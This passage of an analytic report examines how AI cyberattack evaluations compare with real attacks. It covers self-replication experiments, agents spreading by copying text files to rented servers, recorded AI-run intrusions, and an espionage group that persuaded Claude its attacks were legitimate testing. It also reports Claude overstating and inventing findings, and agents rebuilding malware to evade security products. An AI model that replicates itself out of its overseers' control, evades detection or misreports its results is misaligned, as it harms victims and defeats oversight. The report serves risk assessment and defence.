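A system's success rate against one target matters less to its spread than the number of targets it can try. If each copy tries n machines before someone removes it, and succeeds against each with probability p, it leaves np new copies on average. The number of copies tends to grow when np is above 1. Two suitable targets are enough when p is 81%, and four when p is 33%. If, for illustration, only one machine in 100 were both vulnerable and powerful enough, an agent with the 81% success rate would have to try about 124 machines before someone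 removed it. Palisade named the targets, so its agents did not have to search for them. By the same formula, however, a low success rate offers little protection if a copy can keep trying for months without anyone noticing.

The following month, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) described a laboratory experiment with an AI-driven worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer without human input. According to Zhou and Freeman's summary, the agents found and broke into machines on a cluster of AI processors and copied model weights across it. Nearly every machine on such a cluster can run the model, so an agent doesn't have to search for a suitable one.

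In their own study, published in October 2026, Zhou and Freeman examined whether an AI system could spread through cheap household devices, such as television boxes, instead of relying on data centres. The number of copies might take days to double. In one test, a small model got another AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

*Claude团队又搞事* (2026), from the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), reports a full replication test in which GLM-5.2, an open model, tried to take over eight machines on an isolated network and install an AI model on each. It succeeded on all eight in four of the five runs and on seven in the other. The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that the researchers had removed some security steps from these tests.

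GLM-5.2 also installed a separate model rather than copying itself. That model had 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model's weights), small enough to run on modest hardware. For the spread to continue without GLM-5.2, the small model would have to carry out the next attack, but Zhou and Freeman found that models of up to 30 billion parameters still made mistakes over the full sequence. They expected small models to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if past progress continued, and replicators that carry their own weights to become possible soon after.

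Speed is another obstacle. The researchers ran a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 television boxes, where it produced 0.39 tokens per second, or about a million tokens a month. An agent that slow might survive on neglected devices for a long time, but it would struggle with anything that requires a quick response, such as reacting to a defender.

Separate trials can also make replication look harder than it is. In the same study, when each generation of copies passed its troubleshooting notes to the next, the success rate for installing the model rose from 45% to as much as 84%. Evaluators who reset everything between attempts, as Pan and colleagues did, would miss this improvement. Resetting makes the trials closer to independent, but copies spreading in the wild would have no reason to start from scratch.

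### Replication without weights

All of these experiments involved copying a model. An agent that rents access to a model over the internet, as most agents do, may not need to copy the model to replicate. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from early 2026, considers agents like OpenClaw, the one that Sophos tried on its old network. A set of text files totaling about 50 kilobytes distinguishes one OpenClaw agent from another. The software is free to download, and the model runs on a company's servers. To replicate, the agent only has to copy its text files to another server and start the software there. The essay estimates that the files are less than a millionth the size of a large model's weights and would take about a second to upload.

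For such an agent, a test that requires stealing weights is too strict. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of meeting each of the other three requirements but only a 5% chance of stealing its weights. If the requirements are independent, it has a 1.7% chance of meeting all four and a 34% chance of meeting the other three. An evaluator who took the failed theft as proof of safety would be badly wrong about this kind of replication. AISI had limited its claim to the model of replication it was considering, and *RepliBench* includes the case of an agent with only rented access. *RepliBench* also scores each area separately, so readers can leave out the score for stealing weights.

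Other requirements may be easier to meet too. Some hosting services are free, and a user may already have given the agent a credit card number, so the agent might not have to pass an identity check. But it would eventually need money to pay for the model. The essay reports that some agents' attempts to earn money succeed while many fail, and that hype makes the evidence hard to judge.

Relying on a rented model also makes the agent easier to stop. The company that runs the model can block the agent, and the hosting service can shut down its server. The agent could switch to another provider or to an open-weight model, but the new model would have to be good enough. The essay's author expects the harm to resemble that of computer viruses and considers the theft of a powerful model's weights much more dangerous.

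The essay describes a threat but offers no success rates of its own. It proposes testing, among other things, whether an agent can set up and pay for its own hosting, stay active there for a week and create further copies. The week-long requirement would be a useful addition, because a trial that ends when the copy starts can't show whether someone would have shut it down soon afterwards.

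## What recorded attacks show

Spies and criminals have used AI agents against real organisations since at least 2025. Public accounts of these attacks rarely give a success rate that could be compared with a test score, but they show which of the tests' simplifications also hold in real attacks. The attackers had no planted route to follow and no guarantee that a given victim was vulnerable. But they could choose weak victims and move on after a failure, and some finished within hours.

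### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code to try to break into the networks of about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirms only "a handful" of successful intrusions.

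If "a handful" means three to five, the group succeeded against 10% to 17% of its targets. With so few targets, this estimate is rough, since three successes in 30 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 2% to 27%. It may also be too low, because Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, and because it spent the ten days after the discovery banning the group's accounts, which may have stopped some intrusions that would have worked.

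Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based partly on the volume and pace of the requests, which at times reached several per second. People chose the targets and decided when Claude could go from exploring a network to attacking it, whether it could use stolen logins to go further, and which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and getting in, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

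Those few minutes may have mattered more than their length suggests, because Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported logins that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. Someone had to check every result, which Anthropic described as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. ARTEMIS made similar false claims on Stanford's network.

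The campaign is therefore evidence about a model with supervisors who picked its targets and could catch its mistakes. An agent in one of AISI's ranges has no such help, but it starts with a foothold and faces a small network, and Claude had neither advantage. The tools used in the tests are roughly realistic, since the group relied overwhelmingly on freely available security tools.

### From supervised to unattended attacks

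The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for policymakers published that February, said nobody had yet reported an end-to-end attack by a general-purpose AI system in the real world. It explained that agents couldn't reliably carry out long attacks. They ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had already done and failed to recover from simple errors. This matched the test results of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the best models available that winter, never finished AISI's simulated attack on a company.

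The finding was out of date by July. The News International's *Researchers uncover first fully autonomous AI ransomware attack* (2026) describes an operation that the security company Sysdig attributed entirely to an AI agent. The agent scouted its target, stole logins, moved through the network and destroyed data, with no person directly steering it. In September, Fadilpašić's *Autonomous AI agent hit Spanish firm with vulnerability scans* (2026) reported that an autonomous agent had got into a Spanish company's files, though the investigation was still under way.

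In November, Google announced another "first", an attack that its analysts believed Russian-speaking hackers had carried out with no human involvement at any stage (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The hackers' system watched for newly published security fixes, worked out which flaw each one repaired, and wrote and launched an attack on that flaw. Data on the hackers' server suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites.

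Google's and Sysdig's claims may both be right, because Google's covers finding the flaw as well as using it in an attack. Both companies sell security services, so they have a commercial reason to announce a first, but two separate reports within five months make it hard to argue that such attacks don't happen.

The claim of "no human involvement" also needs qualifying, because someone wrote the system, and a file in it told the user where to enter the access keys for the AI models. Evaluators are involved in much the same way when they set up a range, give an agent its goal and budget, and leave it to run. In this respect, the attack was closer to a test than the 2025 campaign was. But neither Sysdig's case nor Google's includes a count of failed attempts, so the cases show that unattended attacks can work, but not how often they do.

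Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Most of the serious cases Anthropic saw still involved people. In most of the hacking cases, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. A way of working that Anthropic had seen in one suspected state group in 2025 had spread to lone individuals and criminals, helped by free software that links AI models to hacking tools.

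### No rise in attacks, and then a marked one

As of September 2026, the number of attacks had apparently not gone up, as it should have if AI had made them so much easier. Software makers were issuing fixes at a record rate as people used AI to find more flaws, but Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. A lack of ability is not a convincing explanation for the difference, because agents from four AI companies had reached real systems during security evaluations that summer.

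Two months later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, across several sectors. This is compatible with the earlier statement, because the rise began at about the time that statement was made. The agency attributed the rise largely to free attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

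This suggests that attackers had lacked access more than ability. Open-weight models lag by four to seven months, so one about as good as April's Mythos Preview would have become freely available between August and November. The timing fits, but it could be a coincidence. Attackers may instead have needed the summer to learn the new software.

The NCSC also found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that their tools gave them nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. The difference was that the agents were faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. Good basic security would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. The victims seem much closer to the "weakly defended and vulnerable" companies that AISI said Mythos Preview could attack than to AISI's hardened Zero Energy range. But they weren't all small. Martin writes that one of the free attack tools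 was reportedly behind a breach of the European Commission in October.

Google counted 22 previously unknown flaws that attackers exploited in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025, Otto reports. Attackers could be finding more new flaws even though the rise that the NCSC saw came from old ones, because Google counted flaws rather than attacks. One attacker might use a new flaw against a single embassy while thousands of others try old passwords.

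Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some of the attacks the NCSC described caused downtime, and others left the attacker with a foothold for later use. Many tests would count both as failed attacks. If an agent crashed Marlow's payroll server without copying the database, a range that scored only the theft would record no success, even though Marlow's drivers might go unpaid.

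### Many targets at low odds

An agent that fails against most organisations can still do a lot of damage if its operator doesn't care which ones it gets into. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of success against each target, roughly the lowest estimate for the espionage campaign. With 30 targets, the expected number of successes is 30 × 0.1 = 3. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

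$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^{30} \approx 96\%$$

The attempts may not be independent, because companies can share weaknesses. Shared weaknesses don't change the average damage, but they concentrate it in rarer, larger disasters. In the extreme case, all 30 companies rely on the same product and the attack works on all of them or none. The attacker still expects three successes, but the chance of at least one falls from 96% to 10%, and when the attack works, all 30 companies lose their data on the same day.

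Attackers do even better when they can tell which targets are weak. Suppose attacks succeed 82% of the time against the one company in ten that is badly protected, and 2% of the time against the rest. The average success rate is still 10%. An attacker who picks 30 companies at random expects three successes, but one who scans 300 companies first and attacks only the 30 weak ones expects about 25. Marlow's risk depends almost entirely on which group it is in, which can't be determined from the average.

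A campaign that Amazon uncovered early in 2026 worked in much this way. The Hacker News (2026) reported that between 11 January and 18 February, a Russian-speaking criminal used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in 55 countries. Amazon considered the attacker unsophisticated. It did not see the attacker exploit any flaws in the firewalls' software, and attributed the success to weak passwords and login pages left open to the internet. When the attacker met better defences, they "simply moved on to softer targets", according to an Amazon security chief quoted by Cybersecurity Dive.

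Nobody has published the number of firewalls the attacker tried, but if it was 60,000, the success rate was only 1%.

An attacker's freedom to choose targets restores free retries and guaranteed solvability more than it restores the other seven simplifications. A failed break-in may alert Marlow, but it doesn't usually alert other hauliers. Any one company may have no usable weakness, but among several hundred, at least one almost certainly does. Retries still carry some risk, because an AI company can ban the attacker. If each target carried a 5% risk of a ban that ended the campaign, an attacker with a 10% success rate would try 20 targets on average and break into two. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own machines doesn't face this risk.

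Being able to choose targets helps attackers less when only one organisation has what they want. The spies of 2025 wanted intelligence from particular companies and governments, so they couldn't switch to whichever organisation was easiest to hack. Success against a specific, well-defended target matters much more to them, and recorded attacks provide little evidence of how often agents achieve it.

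### Defenders who arrive too late

Most ranges have no active defender, and recorded attacks suggest that this is sometimes close to realistic. In one case that Anthropic disrupted, the attacker went from a single stolen login token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login data from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Marlow's contractor watches for alerts only at night, so a three-hour attack that began at nine in the morning would be over well before the shift started.

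Automated defences that no person monitors may also be weaker than they look. A group that Anthropic linked to Russian espionage had agents check whether security products recognised its malware and rebuild it until the products no longer did. The group could keep trying, much as an agent can in a test.

However, the NCSC observed that current agents are noisy and easy to detect. A company that does respond quickly should therefore be able to stop many of them. The agency warned that agents might become harder to detect if the makers of attack software start to prioritise stealth.

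Automatic scoring is also partly realistic. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued that attackers get a clear signal when an attack works, which suits automated tools, while defenders often can't tell whether they have succeeded and may break a live system by trying (Martin summarises the argument). The signal is clear for an attack's final result but less clear at earlier steps. In the espionage campaign, Claude reported stolen logins that turned out to be useless.

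### What the record leaves out

The largest public list of such attacks, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), had 289 entries by 17 November 2026. It separates attacks in which AI did some of the break-in work, alone or with human direction, from those in which it only assisted a person:

| Year | Reported attacks | AI did attack work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
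| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

The AI ran the attack on its own in 25 of the 289 cases. The trend is steep, but the compilers warn that their counts reflect what people noticed and wrote up. Security companies looked harder for AI in 2026 than in 2024, and an autonomous attack is more newsworthy than a well-written scam email. Only 57 of the entries have reports from two or more independent publishers. MIT researchers who classify all kinds of AI incidents give a similar warning about voluntary reporting.

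Incident lists are especially bad at showing how often attacks succeed. Let s be the true success rate, a the chance that a successful attack becomes public, and b the chance that a failed one does. The share of public attacks that succeeded is then

$$\frac{s\,a}{s\,a + (1-s)\,b}$$

If 10% of attacks succeeded, and half of the successes but only 1% of the failures became public, about 85% of publicly known attacks would be successes. The espionage campaign is unusually informative because Anthropic could see the group's failed attempts as well as its successes.

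Undetected attacks bias the record in other ways. If agents carried out equal numbers of noisy and quiet attacks, and defenders noticed 90% of the noisy ones and 10% of the quiet ones, then 90% of the known attacks would be noisy. We would expect the NCSC's finding if agents really are noisy, but also if defenders were missing the quiet attacks.

AI companies have the same difficulty with their own users. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found them through automated safeguards and investigations, so the 832 don't include any user who evaded both. Some detected attacks never get far enough to have a result. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes an attacker who had an exploit for a previously unknown flaw and planned to use it widely. Google believed AI had developed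 the exploit. Google may have prevented its wide use by finding it first, so we don't know how well it would have worked.

The recorded attackers also had worse models than the evaluators did, and commercial models came with safeguards. The 2025 espionage group had to persuade Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing, while AISI tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards switched off. Up to August 2026, Anthropic found malicious hacking only with its weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none with Fable or Mythos. That could mean the safeguards on the stronger models worked, or that Anthropic missed some misuse. Either way, the difference between Mythos Preview's score on a range and a success rate in recorded attacks would not measure the realism gap, because part of it would come from the difference in models. The espionage group achieved its success rate of about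 one in ten with a 2025 model under human supervision, and a model released in late 2026 could do much better against the same 30 targets.

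## How evaluators adjust an idealized score

Nobody has a reliable success rate for real AI attacks, so evaluators can't calculate the realism gap by subtracting that rate from a test score. Instead they limit what they claim, run extra tests or estimate a correction. These methods can show which conditions matter, but none yet turns a test score into a reliable real-world success rate, mainly because evaluators know so little about how often defenders would stop an AI attacker. A test can still support a decision without that rate, since failing an easy task is usually more informative than passing one.

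### Claiming only what the test covered

The easiest correction is to keep the score and limit the written conclusion to the tested conditions. In April, AISI did this by specifying the kind of company that Mythos Preview could attack. In December, AISI said that the Astra models could compromise "a more secure network without human help" and that it had switched off their safeguards. Zorz adds that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

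A limited claim can be accurate and still mislead, because readers drop its conditions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that some coverage of Zero Energy described a model doing in five hours what had taken people five months. AISI had spent those five months building the range, so the coverage compared the time taken to build it with the time taken to break into it.

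According to Thesis9, AISI also asked readers to treat the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". That holds on the range itself, where better tools or a bigger budget could only reveal more ability. But a good security team at a real company could push the success rate far below what AISI measured, so the result is not a floor there.

A limited claim also doesn't help anyone whose situation differs from the test. AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't say precisely how much harder. Marlow Freight's network resembles neither, so its managers would have to guess how vulnerable it is.

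### Changing one condition at a time

Evaluators can measure the effect of one idealization by running the same model on the same tasks with and without it. Researchers have already run paired tests that removed a named target, switched on software protections or added live defenders. Thesis9 reports that AISI plans another comparison after the router mistake on Zero Energy, and that the next version will have two separate starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside. Comparing results from the two should show how much of the difficulty comes from getting into the network.

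A paired test measures the effect for one model on one network, and that effect can vary a lot. In their summary, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues give attackers a success rate of 41% to 100% without defenders and 0% to 55% with them. Some of their own results are above the second range. When a single AI defender protected one machine on their 30-machine network, the attacker still captured at least 60% of the flags.

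Evaluators also can't work out the combined effect of two changes from the effect of each one alone. For example, an agent might reach the payroll server in 60% of runs on the Marlow range. Taking away its foothold might halve that to 30%, and so might adding a defender. With both changes, the rate would be 15% if each halved the successes the other left, 30% if both stopped the same runs, and 0% if each stopped every success the other left.

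Testing every combination of nine simplifications, each either present or absent, would show how they affect the score, but it would require 2⁹ = 512 versions of a single range. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run on Zero Energy, ten runs of each version would cost about $860,000 in model use alone. Ten runs would also be too few, because an evaluator needs about 100 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in success rate from 60% to 40%. In practice, evaluators have to pick the few conditions they expect to matter most, and active defence is the obvious first choice.

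### Penalising alerts

A range could record every action that would set off an alert and lower the agent's score for each one. AISI's April ranges had no such penalty, and published results that deduct points for alerts are hard to find. For example, if each alert gave defenders a one in five chance of stopping the attack, a run that reached the payroll server after three alerts would count as 0.8³, or 0.51, of a success, and one that reached it after ten would count as 0.11.

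The evaluator has to invent the "one in five" figure or borrow it from a particular company. The number of alerts also depends on the monitoring product, as AISI found on its own cloud platform.

Applying a penalty for noise to old runs would be unfair to the agent, because it had no reason to be quiet and the records can't show how quiet it could have been. Evaluators would have to explain the penalty in the instructions and run the test again.

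Google DeepMind tested evasion as a separate skill instead. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) report in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* that Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 40% of attempts at evasion tasks, such as avoiding discovery and hiding who was responsible, and in 6.25% of attempts at tasks that involved exploiting weaknesses. They suspect the evasion tasks went better partly because those tasks required fewer long sequences of exactly worded commands.

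Multiplying an evasion score by an attack score would not give the probability of an undetected, successful attack, because an agent that hides well when hiding is its only task may fail to do so when it has trouble breaking into a server.

### How much depends on the detection rate

Take an attack of 32 steps, the length of The Last Ones, and assume that at each step defenders have the same independent chance d of catching and stopping the attacker. If the model's success rate in an undefended test is T, its success rate against these defenders is

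$$T \times (1-d)^{32}$$

With d at 5%, about 19% of otherwise successful attacks survive. The table applies this to a model that finishes 30% of its test runs and to one that finishes all of them:

| Chance of being stopped at each step | Successful attacks that survive | Result for a 30% test score | Result for a 100% test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 52% | 16% | 52% |
| 5% | 19% | 6% | 19% |
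| 10% | 3% | 1% | 3% |

The detection rate matters much more here than the test score. Raising the score from 30% to 100% multiplies the real success rate by 3.3, while lowering the detection rate from 10% to 2% of steps multiplies it by 15. A model that scores 30% is therefore more likely to succeed against a company that stops 2% of steps than a model that scores 100% is against a company that stops 10%.

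No one has published a detection rate of this kind for AI agents across ordinary companies, and indirect evidence is consistent with a very wide range of rates. Missotten and colleagues cite an industry estimate that intruders in 2024 went unnoticed for a median of 11 days, down from 205 days in 2014. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours. If the chance of detection were constant over time, an attack that short would go unnoticed 96% of the time, which is equivalent to a 0.13% chance of detection at each of 32 steps.

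That estimate is probably too favourable to the attacker. A fast agent can carry out days' worth of suspicious activity in a few hours, and companies that remove an intruder within minutes may never appear in such statistics. But the estimate is based on real intrusions, and it gives a survival rate of 96%, compared with 19% under the assumed 5%.

The assumption of independence is doubtful too. If half of all companies have nobody watching and the other half have a 10% chance of stopping an attacker at each step, the average detection rate is still 5%. But about 52% of attacks survive, nearly all of them against the unwatched companies. An evaluator who used the average would estimate 19%.

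Other kinds of dependence work against the attacker. Marlow's contractor might ignore one odd login but investigate when a second follows an hour later, so the risk of detection would grow as the attack went on. Detection may also be linked to success, because an agent that gets stuck tends to repeat itself and make more noise. The runs that would have succeeded without intervention may therefore be quieter than average.

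### What 12 successes in 12 runs can show

GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. The usual 95% interval for a success rate leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its lower limit is the rate p at which 12 straight successes would happen 2.5% of the time:

$$p^{12} = 0.025, \qquad p = 0.025^{1/12} \approx 0.74$$

The model's true success rate on the range is therefore likely to be between 74% and 100%. (Putting the whole 5% chance of error at the lower end gives a limit of 78%.)

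That is a fairly narrow interval for 12 runs, but it accounts only for chance variation between runs. Suppose the attack had 32 steps and defenders had a 5% chance of stopping it at each one. The interval of 74% to 100% would become 14% to 19%. If that chance could be anywhere from 2% to 10%, the success rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 52%. Another thousand runs would make the 14% to 19% range much narrower but hardly change the 3% to 52% range. The realism gap could be larger still, because this calculation includes only one of the simplifications.

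METR's confidence intervals have the same limitation. METR calculates them by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from its own results and seeing how much the estimate changes. This shows how sensitive a time horizon is to the particular tasks METR included, but no sample can contain a kind of work that METR never tested.

### Fitting success against messiness

In METR's 2025 study, each extra point of messiness went with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower among tasks of the same length. An evaluator could use that relationship to correct a score for messier work. For a model that succeeds 70% of the time on tasks with a messiness of 3.2, which was the average for METR's longer tasks, the estimate for an equally long job with a messiness of 8 would be

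$$70 - 8 \times (8 - 3.2) \approx 32\%$$

For a job with a messiness of 12, the same calculation gives slightly less than zero. Writing a good research paper is about that messy, and some models obviously can succeed at such work sometimes. None of METR's tasks scored above 8, so there is no evidence that the straight line continues beyond 8.

The method also gives every kind of messiness the same weight. An opponent who exploits the agent's mistakes adds one point, as does an environment that changes during the task, so the method would subtract 8 percentage points for an active defender. But on one network that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested, adding defenders cut the attacker's success from 100% to zero.

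A relationship that holds in one set of tasks may not exist in another. METR's January 2026 account mentions SWE-Lancer, a collection of priced software jobs. OpenAI found that a job's price didn't predict whether a model would succeed, even though price should be a decent guide to how many hours an engineer would need. The account's author still doesn't know why. METR publishes its main time horizons without a messiness correction, which is sensible because messiness predicts success only loosely.

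### Finding the stage that holds attackers back

Google DeepMind's framework is meant to identify which test results would matter most to an attacker. Rodriguez and colleagues analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real cyberattacks and selected seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing and malware. They divided attacks into stages, from researching the target to achieving the final goal. They then used records of past breaches and a survey of experts to help identify the bottlenecks, the stages where attackers need the most time, effort or skill.

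Suppose stealing Marlow's payroll data takes a skilled person 40 hours: two studying the company, 30 finding and exploiting a weakness, and eight moving through the network and copying the data. A model that did all the studying would save two hours, or 5% of the work. A model that cut the time for the second stage by 90% would save 27 hours, or 68%. An evaluator should therefore pay more attention to the second model, even if the first has a higher average score across the three stages.

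Moving through the network and copying the data would then become the bottleneck, taking eight of the remaining 13 hours, so an analysis from the previous year would direct attention to the wrong stage.

Rodriguez and colleagues chose 50 unpublished challenges that tested bottleneck skills. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11, including four of the eight easy ones but only one of the 12 hard ones. The researchers judged that it couldn't give attackers breakthrough capabilities. The model could run only 30 commands per challenge, though, so it may have failed some challenges that it could have solved with a higher limit.

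The framework helps evaluators choose and interpret tests, but it doesn't remove the tests' simplifications, and the 50 challenges were still capture-the-flag tasks. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of the resources an attacker needs for each stage are subjective. Some stages also have hardly any tests. When Missotten and colleagues compared six benchmarks with MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, they found the coverage partial and uneven and called for more tests of what happens after the initial break-in.

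### Asking experts to translate the score

The most ambitious correction goes all the way from a benchmark score to expected damage. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe nine models of this kind, a project led by the nonprofit SaferAI. One covers ransomware attacks on small companies, which would include Marlow. Each model multiplies four quantities:

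$$\text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker per year} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}$$

To estimate the chance of success, Murray and colleagues divide the attack into steps based on MITRE ATT&CK. They don't assume that the steps are independent. Instead they ask experts how likely each step is to succeed once the attacker has completed the one before:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(s_1) \times P(s_2 \mid s_1) \times \dots \times P(s_n \mid s_{n-1})$$

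This can make a big difference, as with the separately tested parts of replication. If an agent succeeds half the time at each of two steps, but 90% of the time at the second once it has managed the first, it completes both 45% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if the steps were independent.

The experts answered these questions for several levels of AI ability. The researchers defined each level by the hardest benchmark task that a model can solve. The benchmarks are Cybench and BountyBench, which contains 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The ransomware model alone required 50 estimates from each expert. Nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached took part, and they revised their answers after a group discussion. A simulation then drew repeatedly from the experts' ranges to produce a range for annual losses.

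This method improves on a simple discount by making each assumption visible. A critic who thinks small companies detect intruders more often than the experts assumed can change that estimate and recalculate the total.

The numbers are still informed guesses. Murray and colleagues say no objectively verifiable data link a benchmark score to success in real attacks. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the estimate for attackers without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the starting figure. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The experts disagreed most about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage, so even a perfect estimate of the realism gap would leave much of the risk uncertain.

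For the other eight attack types, Murray and colleagues replaced the experts with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they instructed to answer as five different specialists. On the ransomware model, Claude's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. In some cases the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was more than ten times Claude's. Where Claude and the experts agreed, they might have shared mistaken beliefs about real attacks.

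Some of the results look like artifacts of the method. For two of the nine attack types, the best AI of 2025 appeared to lower the expected damage. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to Claude giving narrower ranges than the original ones, which removed some of the worst outcomes. They advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, and that seems right. The models are more useful for showing which missing measurement would reduce the uncertainty most.

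They also need updating as AI improves. The best model in the study solved 55% of Cybench, but in 2026 Mythos Preview solved every Cybench puzzle Anthropic gave it. Murray and colleagues asked about models that can reliably solve the whole benchmark, but a scale that ends there can't distinguish Mythos Preview from more capable models.

### Why a fixed discount doesn't work

A correction that suits one model may not suit the next, just as the effect of hardening a network can differ between models. Irregular's results show how badly a fixed discount could fail. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 22 of Irregular's isolated tasks at least once, and Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 20. Applying the same discount to both scores would have ranked Astra slightly below Sol. But on the hard challenges in FrontierCyber, which use real software and hardware without planted flaws, Astra's average success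 rate was 39%, compared with 17% for Sol. On the easy ones, it was 63%, compared with 14% for Sol.

Neither model solved any of FrontierCyber's "Elite" challenges, so a large downward adjustment would still have been right for the hardest targets. The size of the adjustment depends on the target as well as the model.

Discounts based on how people use AI can go out of date just as quickly. RAND's finding, based on the chatbots of August 2025, no longer held by April 2026, when Sperisen and colleagues used an agent to solve the same challenges. Defenders are using better AI too, so a discount could also become too small.

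Applying a score from an undefended test directly to Marlow assumes a detection rate of zero, which is less plausible than what most experts would guess. A rough correction can therefore be better than none, although some people would object that it is made up. Evaluators can avoid false precision by showing results for several detection rates and saying which evidence, if any, supports each one.

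The realism gap and the elicitation shortfall have different causes, and there is no reason to expect them to be the same size, so the possibility that they cancel doesn't justify leaving scores alone either. If the gap were between 10 and 60 percentage points and the shortfall between 0 and 30, a reported score could be anywhere from 20 points too low to 60 points too high.

Evaluators can reduce the shortfall by giving models more time and better tools, although Constantin reports that AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra ran only from 10 to 13 November. Safety measures can also change how realistic a test is. For example, AISI gave agents internet access to mirror a real attacker's tools, but later tightened that access.

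### What a pass and a failure show

A test result can be useful even when nobody can convert it into a real success rate. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model could break into well-defended companies. The evaluator tests it on an easier, undefended range. A model with the harder ability would pass 95% of the time if the evaluator gave it good tools and enough budget. A model without that ability would still pass half the time, because the range is easy. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model has the harder ability becomes

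$$\text{after a pass: } \frac{0.2 \times 0.95}{0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.5} \approx 32\%$$

$$\text{after a failure: } \frac{0.2 \times 0.05}{0.2 \times 0.05 + 0.8 \times 0.5} \approx 2.4\%$$

The pass makes it about 1.5 times as likely that the model has the harder ability, but the failure makes it only about an eighth as likely. A pass becomes even weaker evidence as more models without that ability learn to pass.

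A failure is informative only if the elicitation is good. If poor tools meant that a capable model passed just 60% of the time, a failure would leave the probability at about 17%, barely lower than before. Thesis9 notes that AISI thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different instructions, so its repeated failures are weaker evidence of inability than they appear.

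The test must also be easier in every way that matters. A range with no staff removes one of the attacker's options, so a model could fail there and still get into Marlow by tricking its staff. An early obstacle can have a similar effect, as it did when Mythos Preview got stuck partway through Cooling Tower.

A pass can be strong evidence if the test closely matches the ability being assessed. If only 5% of models without the harder ability could pass, a pass would raise the probability that a model has it from 20% to 83%. Zero Energy is a closer match than The Last Ones was, because Zero Energy's network was hardened and had no planted route.

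The asymmetry also affects when a developer should take precautions. If releasing a dangerous model without precautions does 20 times as much harm as taking unnecessary ones, the developer should take precautions whenever the chance of danger is above 5%. In the example, the chance is 20% before the test and 32% after the model passes, so precautions are justified both times. Relaxing them would be justified only if the model failed. An easy test is therefore useful mainly for ruling out danger, and it loses most of that use once every new model passes.

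### What developers do after a pass

Developers usually follow "if-then" rules, as Murray and colleagues describe them. If a model's results reach a capability threshold, the developer applies extra safeguards, even without proof that the model could succeed against a real company.

For example, OpenAI took precautions with Astra once it couldn't rule out that the model was at "Critical", the level above the "High" it had assigned to GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI also delayed Astra's release.

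After earlier doubt, OpenAI concluded in its November system card, a document describing a model's tests and safeguards, that both GPT-6.2 models met the Critical threshold, the highest level, according to Thesis9. OpenAI still released them, but with tighter safeguards, and limited the version that refuses fewer hacking requests to approved security users.

According to the GPT-6 Astra system card, the safeguards for the earlier Astra model included monitoring complete runs, along with the model's written reasoning, and an alignment test that could block the model from internal use. OpenAI also makes the model refuse a wider range of hacking requests from accounts it considers higher risk.

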